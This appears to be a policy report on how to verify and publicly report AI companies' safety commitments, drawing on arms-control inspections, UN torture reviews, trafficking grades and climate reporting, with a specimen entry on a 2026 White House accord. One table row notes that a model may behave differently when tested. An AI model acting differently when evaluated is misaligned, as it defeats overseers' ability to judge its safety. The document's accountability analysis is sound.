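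The report is particularly important for biological weapons because the treaty has no inspectors. In the 2018 edition, the section on that treaty covered only Russia. The department added profiles of other countries the following year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019). In recent editions, the department has accused Russia and North Korea of maintaining offensive biological weapons programmes.

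Readers cannot check much of the evidence for such accusations, so they cannot tell how strong it is. The U.S. Department of State (2024) explained that it relies on information from American intelligence agencies and on its dealings with other governments. It has a good reason not to publish the details, since intercepting conversations is useful only while the speakers do not know that anyone is listening.

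The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* argued that the 2020 edition of the report assigned blame while offering little evidence. The federation was more suspicious because the Trump administration was abandoning arms control commitments at the time, and a finding that other countries had cheated could help justify doing so.

The United States also judges its own compliance. Internal groups at the Defense Department review whether its programmes comply, and the State Department reports on American compliance in the same document in which it judges America's rivals. The State Department needs the director of national intelligence to agree to the report, and it consults the secretaries of defense and energy and the country's top military officer. This may stop one department from exaggerating, but all these officials work for the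 same president.

Outsiders can give more weight to an American finding where an independent body has examined the same question. They can compare a finding on Syria's chemical weapons with the OPCW's samples and interviews. No international inspectorate can confirm or reject an accusation about biological weapons in Russia or North Korea. The accused government has no duty to respond to the report, though the United States can use a finding to justify sanctions or leaving a treaty.

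### What inspectors could count in AI

AI has some physical parts that resemble weapons on a treaty's list. The most capable models need large numbers of specialised chips, which a few companies make and which developers usually install in large data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists several ways to check whether a country has declared all of its data centres:

- satellite and aerial images, including infrared images, to look for hidden sites
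- records from companies that supply data centres with chips and other specialised equipment
- inspections of suspicious sites
- cameras to detect anyone moving or tampering with chips
- checks of building designs for hidden rooms, based on a practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency

Inspectors could combine suppliers' records with checks of declared data centres, much as they combined different kinds of evidence in Syria. If a supplier's records showed that a company had bought 100,000 chips and its declared data centres held only 80,000, the company would have to explain where the rest were.

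To confirm that a company had not trained a forbidden model, inspectors would need to know how it had used its chips as well as where they were, because the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work. New START's inspectors had an easier job, since any warhead on a deployed missile counted towards the limit whatever its owner planned to do with it. Chips are more like industrial chemicals, which also have permitted and forbidden uses and which inspectors check at the plants that use them.

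In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) found that many of the ideal technical tools for such checks do not exist yet, but argued that wider access, such as physical inspections of data centres, could often substitute for them. This is plausible if governments agree to let inspectors in, but New START shows how quickly that consent can end. Inspectors would also see commercially and militarily valuable information, so companies and governments would want an equivalent of the covers over Russian and American warheads.

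Developers can also train a model across many small sites, which are harder to find than one enormous data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that whistleblowers and records that track each chip from owner to owner could still work.

A limit on computing power may also become outdated, whereas a limit of 1,550 warheads meant much the same in 2026 as in 2011. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, after two years a developer could train an equally capable model with a ninth of the computing power. Inspectors could then confirm that every company was below the limit even as models more capable than it was meant to allow became common. The OPCW has a milder version of this problem. Its head warned in 2025 that new technology was making dangerous synthetic opioids faster, easier and cheaper to produce.

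Other facts about AI have no good equivalent among weapons:

| What an outsider wants to know | Why counting does not settle it |
|---|---|
| Whether anyone has stolen or hidden a model | Its weights are a file, so finding one copy does not rule out others |
| Whether a model is dangerous | The answer depends on which tests people run and how well they run them, and a model may behave differently when tested |
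| Whether a company tested a model carefully enough | Ten superficial tests may reveal less than one thorough test |
| Whether a company kept a dangerous model from release | Someone must judge the company's decision against its threshold |

The stolen model is closer to a biological weapon than to a nuclear one, because a thief needs only one copy to make more. For the other three, inspectors could still check some of the facts behind a company's account, such as whether a test took place on a certain date or whether a named official saw the results before approving a release. METR did some work of this kind at Anthropic, but deciding whether the testing was good enough still depended on expert judgment.

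Speed would matter more in inspections of AI companies than it did in Syria. The bombs that inspectors found there in 2026 had been in storage for years, and destroying them was still worthwhile. If an inspector took even a year to prove that an AI company had skipped a safety test, the company would probably have already replaced the model.

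## What an AI governance report should contain

In five of the nine reporting arrangements compared below, the companies or governments under scrutiny write the reports themselves. Only the UN's torture committee and the UK's Climate Change Committee can routinely expect a reply to their recommendations by a set date.

| Arrangement | Who reports | Common format | Outside check | Judgment on named actors | Duty to respond | Consequence | Evidence of effect |
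|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima framework | Companies | Yes | For completeness only | No | No | Removal from a list | Companies describe better internal coordination |
| White House scorecard | University researchers | 30 indicators | Against companies' own documents | Yes | No | None | None known |
| AI Safety Index | A nonprofit | 37 indicators | Mostly against public documents | Yes | No | None | Two possible changes at companies |
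| Company risk reports | Companies | No | By METR, with permission | Yes, by METR | No | Fines for some breaches of California law | Some improvement in the reports |
| Convention against Torture | Governments | Partly; questions vary by country | By experts, using shadow reports | Yes | Yes, on urgent points | None | Higher rights scores after repeated reviews |
| US trafficking report | The US State Department | Four grades | By embassies and specialists | Yes | No | Loss of aid, often waived | More laws; effect on trafficking unclear |
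| Paris Agreement | Governments | Common tables | By experts with a narrow mandate | Not on ambition | Public questions only | None | Higher pledges in a laboratory game |
| UK Climate Change Committee | An independent public body | Ratings and numbered recommendations | By the committee's own analysts | Yes | Yes, each autumn | None from the report, though campaigners can sue over carbon budgets | Some recommendations carried out |
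| Arms control declarations | Governments | Yes | From none to inspection on site | Yes, where inspectors exist | Varies by treaty | Loss of rights, or a rival's withdrawal | Inspectors exposed false declarations but could not force corrections |

### Which features go with an effect

The evidence is best for the trafficking report and the torture reviews, because researchers compared more than 150 countries for each. Both name the government they judge, return to it repeatedly and use evidence that the government did not supply. The trafficking report carries penalties, but these do not seem to be essential. The torture committee has none, and countries that received no American aid also appeared to respond to their trafficking grades.

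But these features usually occur together, and nine cases are too few to separate their effects. The trafficking grades come from the United States government, and nobody knows whether the same grades from a university would have produced as many laws. The UK's duty to respond exists alongside legal carbon budgets, a professional staff and a Parliament that holds hearings.

Researchers have tested a few features separately in artificial settings. Barrett and Dannenberg varied the timing of reviews in their game with poker chips, and Tingley and Tomz varied whether foreign governments criticised an imaginary American policy. Nobody appears to have compared a report that requires a reply with an otherwise identical report that doesn't, or tested outside verification or published rubrics in the same way.

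The OECD could use the G7 framework to run a crude test of whether checking organisations' claims improves their later reports. It could randomly select 22 of the 44 organisations that have reported, check their claims and ask them to respond to its findings within 60 days. It could then compare the next reports from the two groups. With so few organisations, the test would detect only a large effect, and better reports would not prove that companies had become more careful. But the test would be cheap, and it would provide evidence that no existing AI report provides.

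For now, the case for most of the contents proposed here rests on documented failures that they could have prevented or exposed, not on measured benefits.

### Promises and starting points

A monitoring report should start with a register of commitments. Each entry should give the commitment's exact wording, its date, the organisation that made it, the person or department responsible and the deadline. The register should also keep commitments that have been withdrawn. Anthropic's pledge to pause, for example, would stay listed, marked "withdrawn, 24 February 2026".

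Old promises can also be forgotten when politicians announce new ones. *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (The White House, 2023) records that companies intended their commitments to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. A change of president does not meet that condition. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI made those commitments and have since signed a new accord, so a register should list both.

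A report should name who is responsible for each promise. Otherwise, departments can leave the work to one another, as they can with the Climate Change Committee's latest recommendations. The report should also note which promises have no deadline, because nobody can show that a company has broken an undated promise, such as the pledge to file the new G7 report.

The report should then record a baseline before the deadline and archive copies of the evidence. Anthropic answered much of the first G7 questionnaire with links to a web page it could change at any time. A baseline also shows which promises require nothing new, such as the weakest Paris pledges.

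### Evidence and verdicts

Assessors should publish their rubric before the deadline, so that companies can object to it while they still have time to act. The White House scorecard did not give companies that chance. Two people should score each promise separately and publish their reasons. Assessors should exclude promises that do not apply to a company from its total, or the company will get points for doing nothing, as Nvidia did on watermarking.

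The evidence needs its own grade, separate from the verdict on the company. Four levels would be enough:

| Grade | Kind of evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | An independent body inspected the thing itself | Chemical weapons inspectors verified the destruction of 42 Syrian bombs |
| B | An independent party confirms a particular fact | An outside tester confirms that it had access to a model before release |
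| C | The actor published a dated document that readers can examine | A company's safety framework |
| D | The actor made a claim without supporting documents | OpenAI's statement that an unnamed third party audits its security every year |

Some grade A evidence has to stay secret. The assessor can still use it, provided they tell readers that evidence has been withheld and whether the conclusion depends on it. METR obtained the right to disclose this when it reviewed Anthropic's August risk report.

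Assessors need a fourth finding, "cannot be determined", in addition to "met", "partly met" and "not met". It would have fit most of the companies that scored zero for protecting model weights in the White House study.

One drawback of allowing the finding "cannot be determined" is that a company with something to hide would prefer it to "not met". Assessors can make it less attractive by printing the reason for the finding, such as "the company did not answer two letters", and the number of editions in which it has appeared. If a company promised to publish something and misses the deadline, it has broken its promise and the finding should be "not met". The UN Committee against Torture already reviews some governments that refuse to report, so they cannot fully avoid scrutiny by staying silent.

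### Replies, corrections and interests

The report should print each finding beside the actor's reply, with the date the assessor requested that reply. The British government's replies to the Climate Change Committee show how this layout exposes evasive answers. The assessor should change a finding only in response to new evidence, not a skilful apology.

The report should address each recommendation to someone with the power to carry it out, and give it a status such as "done" or "refused". Each recommendation should also keep the same reference number from one edition to the next, as many of the Climate Change Committee's do.

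A section on what has changed should separate changes in conduct from changes in the report's method. UNEP did this by calculating the emissions gap against both its old and its new path to 1.5°C. The AI Safety Index published no comparable calculation when its reviewers and indicators changed.

A public correction log should show what the publisher changed, when and why, and who approved the change. Publishers could use it to settle discrepancies such as the two grades that the AI Safety Index printed for OpenAI. A log makes changes after publication harder to hide, though it cannot stop someone from tampering with data beforehand, as World Bank staff did. If senior officials overrule the assessors, as they did with Malaysia's trafficking grade, the log should show both grades.

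Finally, the publisher should disclose who pays for the report and what else it wants from the organisations it judges. For example, the World Bank sells advice to governments, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns for regulation. Readers can use such facts to decide which scores to check first, though they do not prove that a particular score is wrong.

### A specimen entry on the White House accord

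On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company undertook to set up four layers of controls:

1. internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to computer systems
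2. an internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
3. an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls work
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three layers

The companies accepted that governments might later turn these steps into law. For now the accord is voluntary, and in September it had no deadlines.

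The White House added further commitments on 3 December, after the companies met its AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. A company that tried and failed to arrange the meeting could argue that it had kept the last commitment.

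The wording on auditors also changed. In September the auditor had to be independent and assess the controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the December statement, in which companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". This version omits the word "independent" and the option of using an evaluator. The September text is the better one for an assessor to apply, because the December meeting was meant to put the accord into practice, not replace it.

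*Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) points out that even the September text does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms like hers, but the omissions can be confirmed in the accord itself. Another auditor, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), adds that a credible market would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them with poor work.

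An entry on this promise could look like this on 6 December 2026, for an imaginary publisher with no ties to the companies:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Commitment | Hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to assess whether safety controls work |
| Source | The accord of 29 September 2026 and the White House statement of 3 December |
| Owners | Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Nvidia (Jensen Huang), OpenAI (Greg Brockman) and SpaceX (Elon Musk, who signed for xAI) |
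| Legal force | None; the accord is voluntary |
| Baseline | Anthropic had let METR study its research since August. OpenAI had claimed in 2025 that an unnamed third party audited its security every year. The publisher has asked the other four for their arrangements before the accord. |
| Indicator | A signed agreement with an outside auditor or evaluator, with its date and scope |
| Rubric | Published on 6 December, 25 days before the deadline |
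| Evidence | For the promise, the White House's published statement; for its fulfilment, none graded yet |
| Finding | Not yet due, for all six companies |
| Companies' replies | Questions go out on 4 January 2027; answers are due by 25 January |
| Changes since the last edition | New entry. The White House added the deadline in December. |
| Recommendation 1, to the White House task force | Set a date by which auditors must finish their first assessments |
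| Recommendation 2, to each company | Publish the auditor's name, the scope of its work and its other business with the company |
| Corrections | None |
| Funding and conflicts | The publisher takes no money from the six companies, the US government or firms that sell AI audits |
| Next update | 1 February 2027 |

The dates come from a White House account of what the companies agreed to, so the first question in the January letter should be whether each company accepts that account. The second should be which of its models the promise covers. This matters particularly for Nvidia because its main business is selling chips.

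Once the deadline passes, the publisher would judge each company separately:

| Finding | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
| Met | The auditor confirms that it signed an agreement by 31 December. The work covers all the areas that the accord lists, and the auditor did not help to design the controls. |
| Partly met | The auditor confirms an agreement signed by 31 December, but the work leaves out an area such as biological threats, or the auditor helped to design some of the controls. |
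| Not met | The company or the auditor acknowledges that they had signed nothing by 31 December, or the only agreement covers something else, such as the security of office computers. |
| Cannot be determined | The company does not reply, or claims to have an auditor but does not provide a name or any evidence that an outsider could check. |

Suppose a company announces on 30 December that it has "engaged a leading firm". This is grade D evidence, and the finding is "cannot be determined". On 20 January the firm confirms that it signed a contract on 29 December covering everything except chemical threats. The evidence rises to grade B and the finding becomes "partly met". If the company extends the contract to chemical threats in March, the next edition records "met late" and keeps the earlier finding visible.

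METR's work at Anthropic is harder to judge. METR takes no payment from the company, so it was not "hired" in the ordinary sense, though an unpaid evaluator may well be more independent than a paid one. The September text's request that companies "partner with" an auditor or evaluator would include an unpaid agreement. But METR finished its eleven weeks inside Anthropic in October, and that study mainly concerned the pace of research, so Anthropic would need a new or continuing agreement that covers its controls.

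Six findings of "met" would show only that six agreements exist. As Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline, so a company could keep its promise on 31 December and still have no assessment a year later. This is the reason for the first recommendation. The second follows from Desai's point that customers need to know who did the assessment, what it covered and what it left out.

Nobody has to act on these findings, though several bodies could. The White House task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, adopted its charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Either body could question a company that missed the deadline. However, the administration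 negotiated the accord and has a political interest in presenting it as a success, much as the State Department had a reason to raise Malaysia's grade. A congressional committee would have less of a conflict of interest, at least if its leaders did not depend on the president.

### How often to publish

AI companies can replace a model within months, while governments can take years to change a law, as Chile did after the UN Committee against Torture criticised its definition of torture.

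A yearly report on AI would often be out of date. The AI Safety Index published its July grades about five weeks after it stopped collecting evidence. With the same delay, readers of a report published every six months would rely on evidence between one and seven months old. The evidence in a yearly report could be 13 months old before the next edition appeared.

When companies are graded more often, a small change in a grade is more likely to reflect a new reviewer rather than a change in the company's conduct. Frequent reports also create more paperwork for companies and leave them less time to act on the last findings.

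The publisher should release different parts of the report at different intervals. It should update the register within two weeks of a deadline, a serious incident or the withdrawal of a promise. It should publish findings every six months, but assessors need to revisit only those for which the evidence has changed. Once a year, it should issue recommendations and request a formal reply, in time for a legislature to hold a hearing. British ministers normally have about three and a half months to answer the Climate Change Committee, which gives officials time to consult several departments and is still short enough for AI.

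Urgent dangers need to be reported sooner than any of these dates. California sets much shorter deadlines for reporting incidents, and a public report can later record whether a company met them, if the state releases enough information.

The work is manageable. A report covering five dated commitments from each of six companies would contain 30 findings. If two assessors scored each finding, they would make 60 judgments, compared with the 960 researchers made for the White House scorecard. Checking the evidence would take much longer than scoring it, particularly if assessors had to interview auditors or examine confidential contracts.

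### Who should publish

A government department can obtain confidential evidence and get a company's attention, but it may soften its findings to protect a trade deal or a political achievement. International organisations depend on their members and tend to avoid verdicts, as the OECD does with the G7 reports. A nonprofit can be blunt, but it usually has to rely on what companies choose to disclose.

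The UK's Climate Change Committee comes closest to combining these strengths, though the governments it judges also appoint its members and fund it. An equivalent for AI would need a law that gave it access to documents and required companies to reply. Fixed terms for members and several years of guaranteed funding would make it harder for ministers to weaken the body quietly.

Until a legislature passes such a law, a university or nonprofit could publish the report without funding from AI companies. The publisher couldn't require companies to reply, so it should find a parliamentary committee, a large investor or a public purchaser willing to ask them to respond to the findings. It should also release its data, as the White House researchers did.

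### The cost to small companies

Desai warns that expensive assessments could exclude smaller developers. Much of the cost of an audit does not depend on the company's size. A $500,000 audit would cost 0.1% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, but 10% for one with $5 million. Small firms also have fewer people to fill in forms.

The simplest way to protect small firms is to judge organisations only on promises they have made or duties that apply to them. None of the six companies in the accord is small. For broader commitments, a small firm could fill in a short form about its riskiest system, while developers of the most capable models would answer the full set of questions. California already places heavier duties on developers with high revenue.

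Revenue is an imperfect guide to danger, however, because a small company could develop a model that helps people make biological weapons. The Paris Agreement lets developing countries report less if they explain what they cannot yet report and estimate when they will improve. Small AI companies could have the same flexibility for everything except tests of the most severe risks. Governments or larger companies could pay for those tests through a common fund, provided the fund chose the testers rather than the donors doing so.

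### The Partnership on AI's tracker and reports

In July 2026 Partnership on AI (2026) announced a Global AI Progress Hub, a public database of what organisations are doing to make AI trustworthy, and an annual report called *Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress*. The Partnership is a nonprofit with more than 150 partner organisations. Its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, said the field has plenty of principles but lacks "a verified, shared baseline" of good practice. The Hub will open to the public in spring 2027.

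Organisations will submit their own entries, divided into actions, progress and outcomes. Partnership on AI's *Progress Through Partnership* explains that the Hub follows the nonprofit's strategic plan, and that the report will evaluate whether the recorded actions produce real-world results. Separating outcomes from actions is a good start, because the G7 reports often fail to distinguish practices from plans. Each edition will build on the last, which should make changes easier to follow.

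The main weakness is that organisations choose what to submit, and a company has little reason to record a promise it broke. Suppose 100 companies make the same promise and 60 keep it. If 30 of those 60 submit an entry, but only two of the 40 that failed do so, 94% of the Hub's entries will be successes, although the true success rate was 60%. Even a careful assessment of those entries would give a misleading picture of the field.

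The Partnership could correct this by entering commitments itself. It plans to expand the Hub to cover the outcomes of AI summits and international governance commitments, so it could start with the public promises companies made in Seoul and leave an entry visibly blank where a company submits nothing. It could also let outsiders add contrary evidence, as campaign groups do with their shadow reports on torture. It already has experience with outside evidence from the AI Incident Database, which it launched in 2020 and which holds more than 1,000 reports of AI failures.

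Neither announcement includes a rubric, a procedure for verifying entries or a duty to answer findings. Partnership on AI's *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026) describes the yearly report as independent, and a working group that includes people from outside the partner network will guide its method. But Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the organisation, and partners are helping to pay for the new work. The report should therefore list its funders and show which members of the working group have ties to companies under assessment, and those members should take no part in the findings about those companies.

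The Partnership's closeness to companies could also be useful. The Partnership could require companies to respond to the report's findings as a condition of partnership, which would give it leverage over them that the Future of Life Institute lacks over the companies it grades. Some partners might leave, but they would have a weaker excuse if the rule required only a reply, not agreement.

The *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* is closer to a monitoring report. Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to measure the progress of 13 named model providers (Smith, 2026, *Report on foundation model impacts released*). They checked whether providers share information on usage, support research into effects on society, report incidents and share feedback from users. They divided these four practices into 19 processes, which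 gives 247 possible findings for the 13 providers.

Pratt and Tanjaya found that several leading organisations are working out what to share while the rest are slow to follow. More is known than ever about how people use the models and how the models might affect jobs, but little is known about how often harms and serious incidents occur. This gap is a reason for a monitoring report to use "cannot be determined", since a provider that reports no incidents may have had none or may not have disclosed them.

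The transparency report builds on the Partnership's 2023 guidance for deploying models safely and its 2025 method for tracking progress. These give the report a common standard, but the standard comes from a nonprofit, so a company such as Alibaba or DeepSeek could fall short of it without breaking a promise. The next edition could mark which of the 19 processes each provider has promised or is legally required to carry out, and treat the rest as recommendations.

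Five of the 13 providers founded the Partnership (Meta did so as Facebook), so the report needs the same disclosures as *Measures of Progress*. The report also covers only four of the six companies in the White House accord, leaving out Nvidia and SpaceX. If the Partnership added those two and used the Hub to track the accord's deadlines, the first entries could be ready when the Hub opens to the public in spring 2027, a few months after the companies' deadline for hiring auditors.
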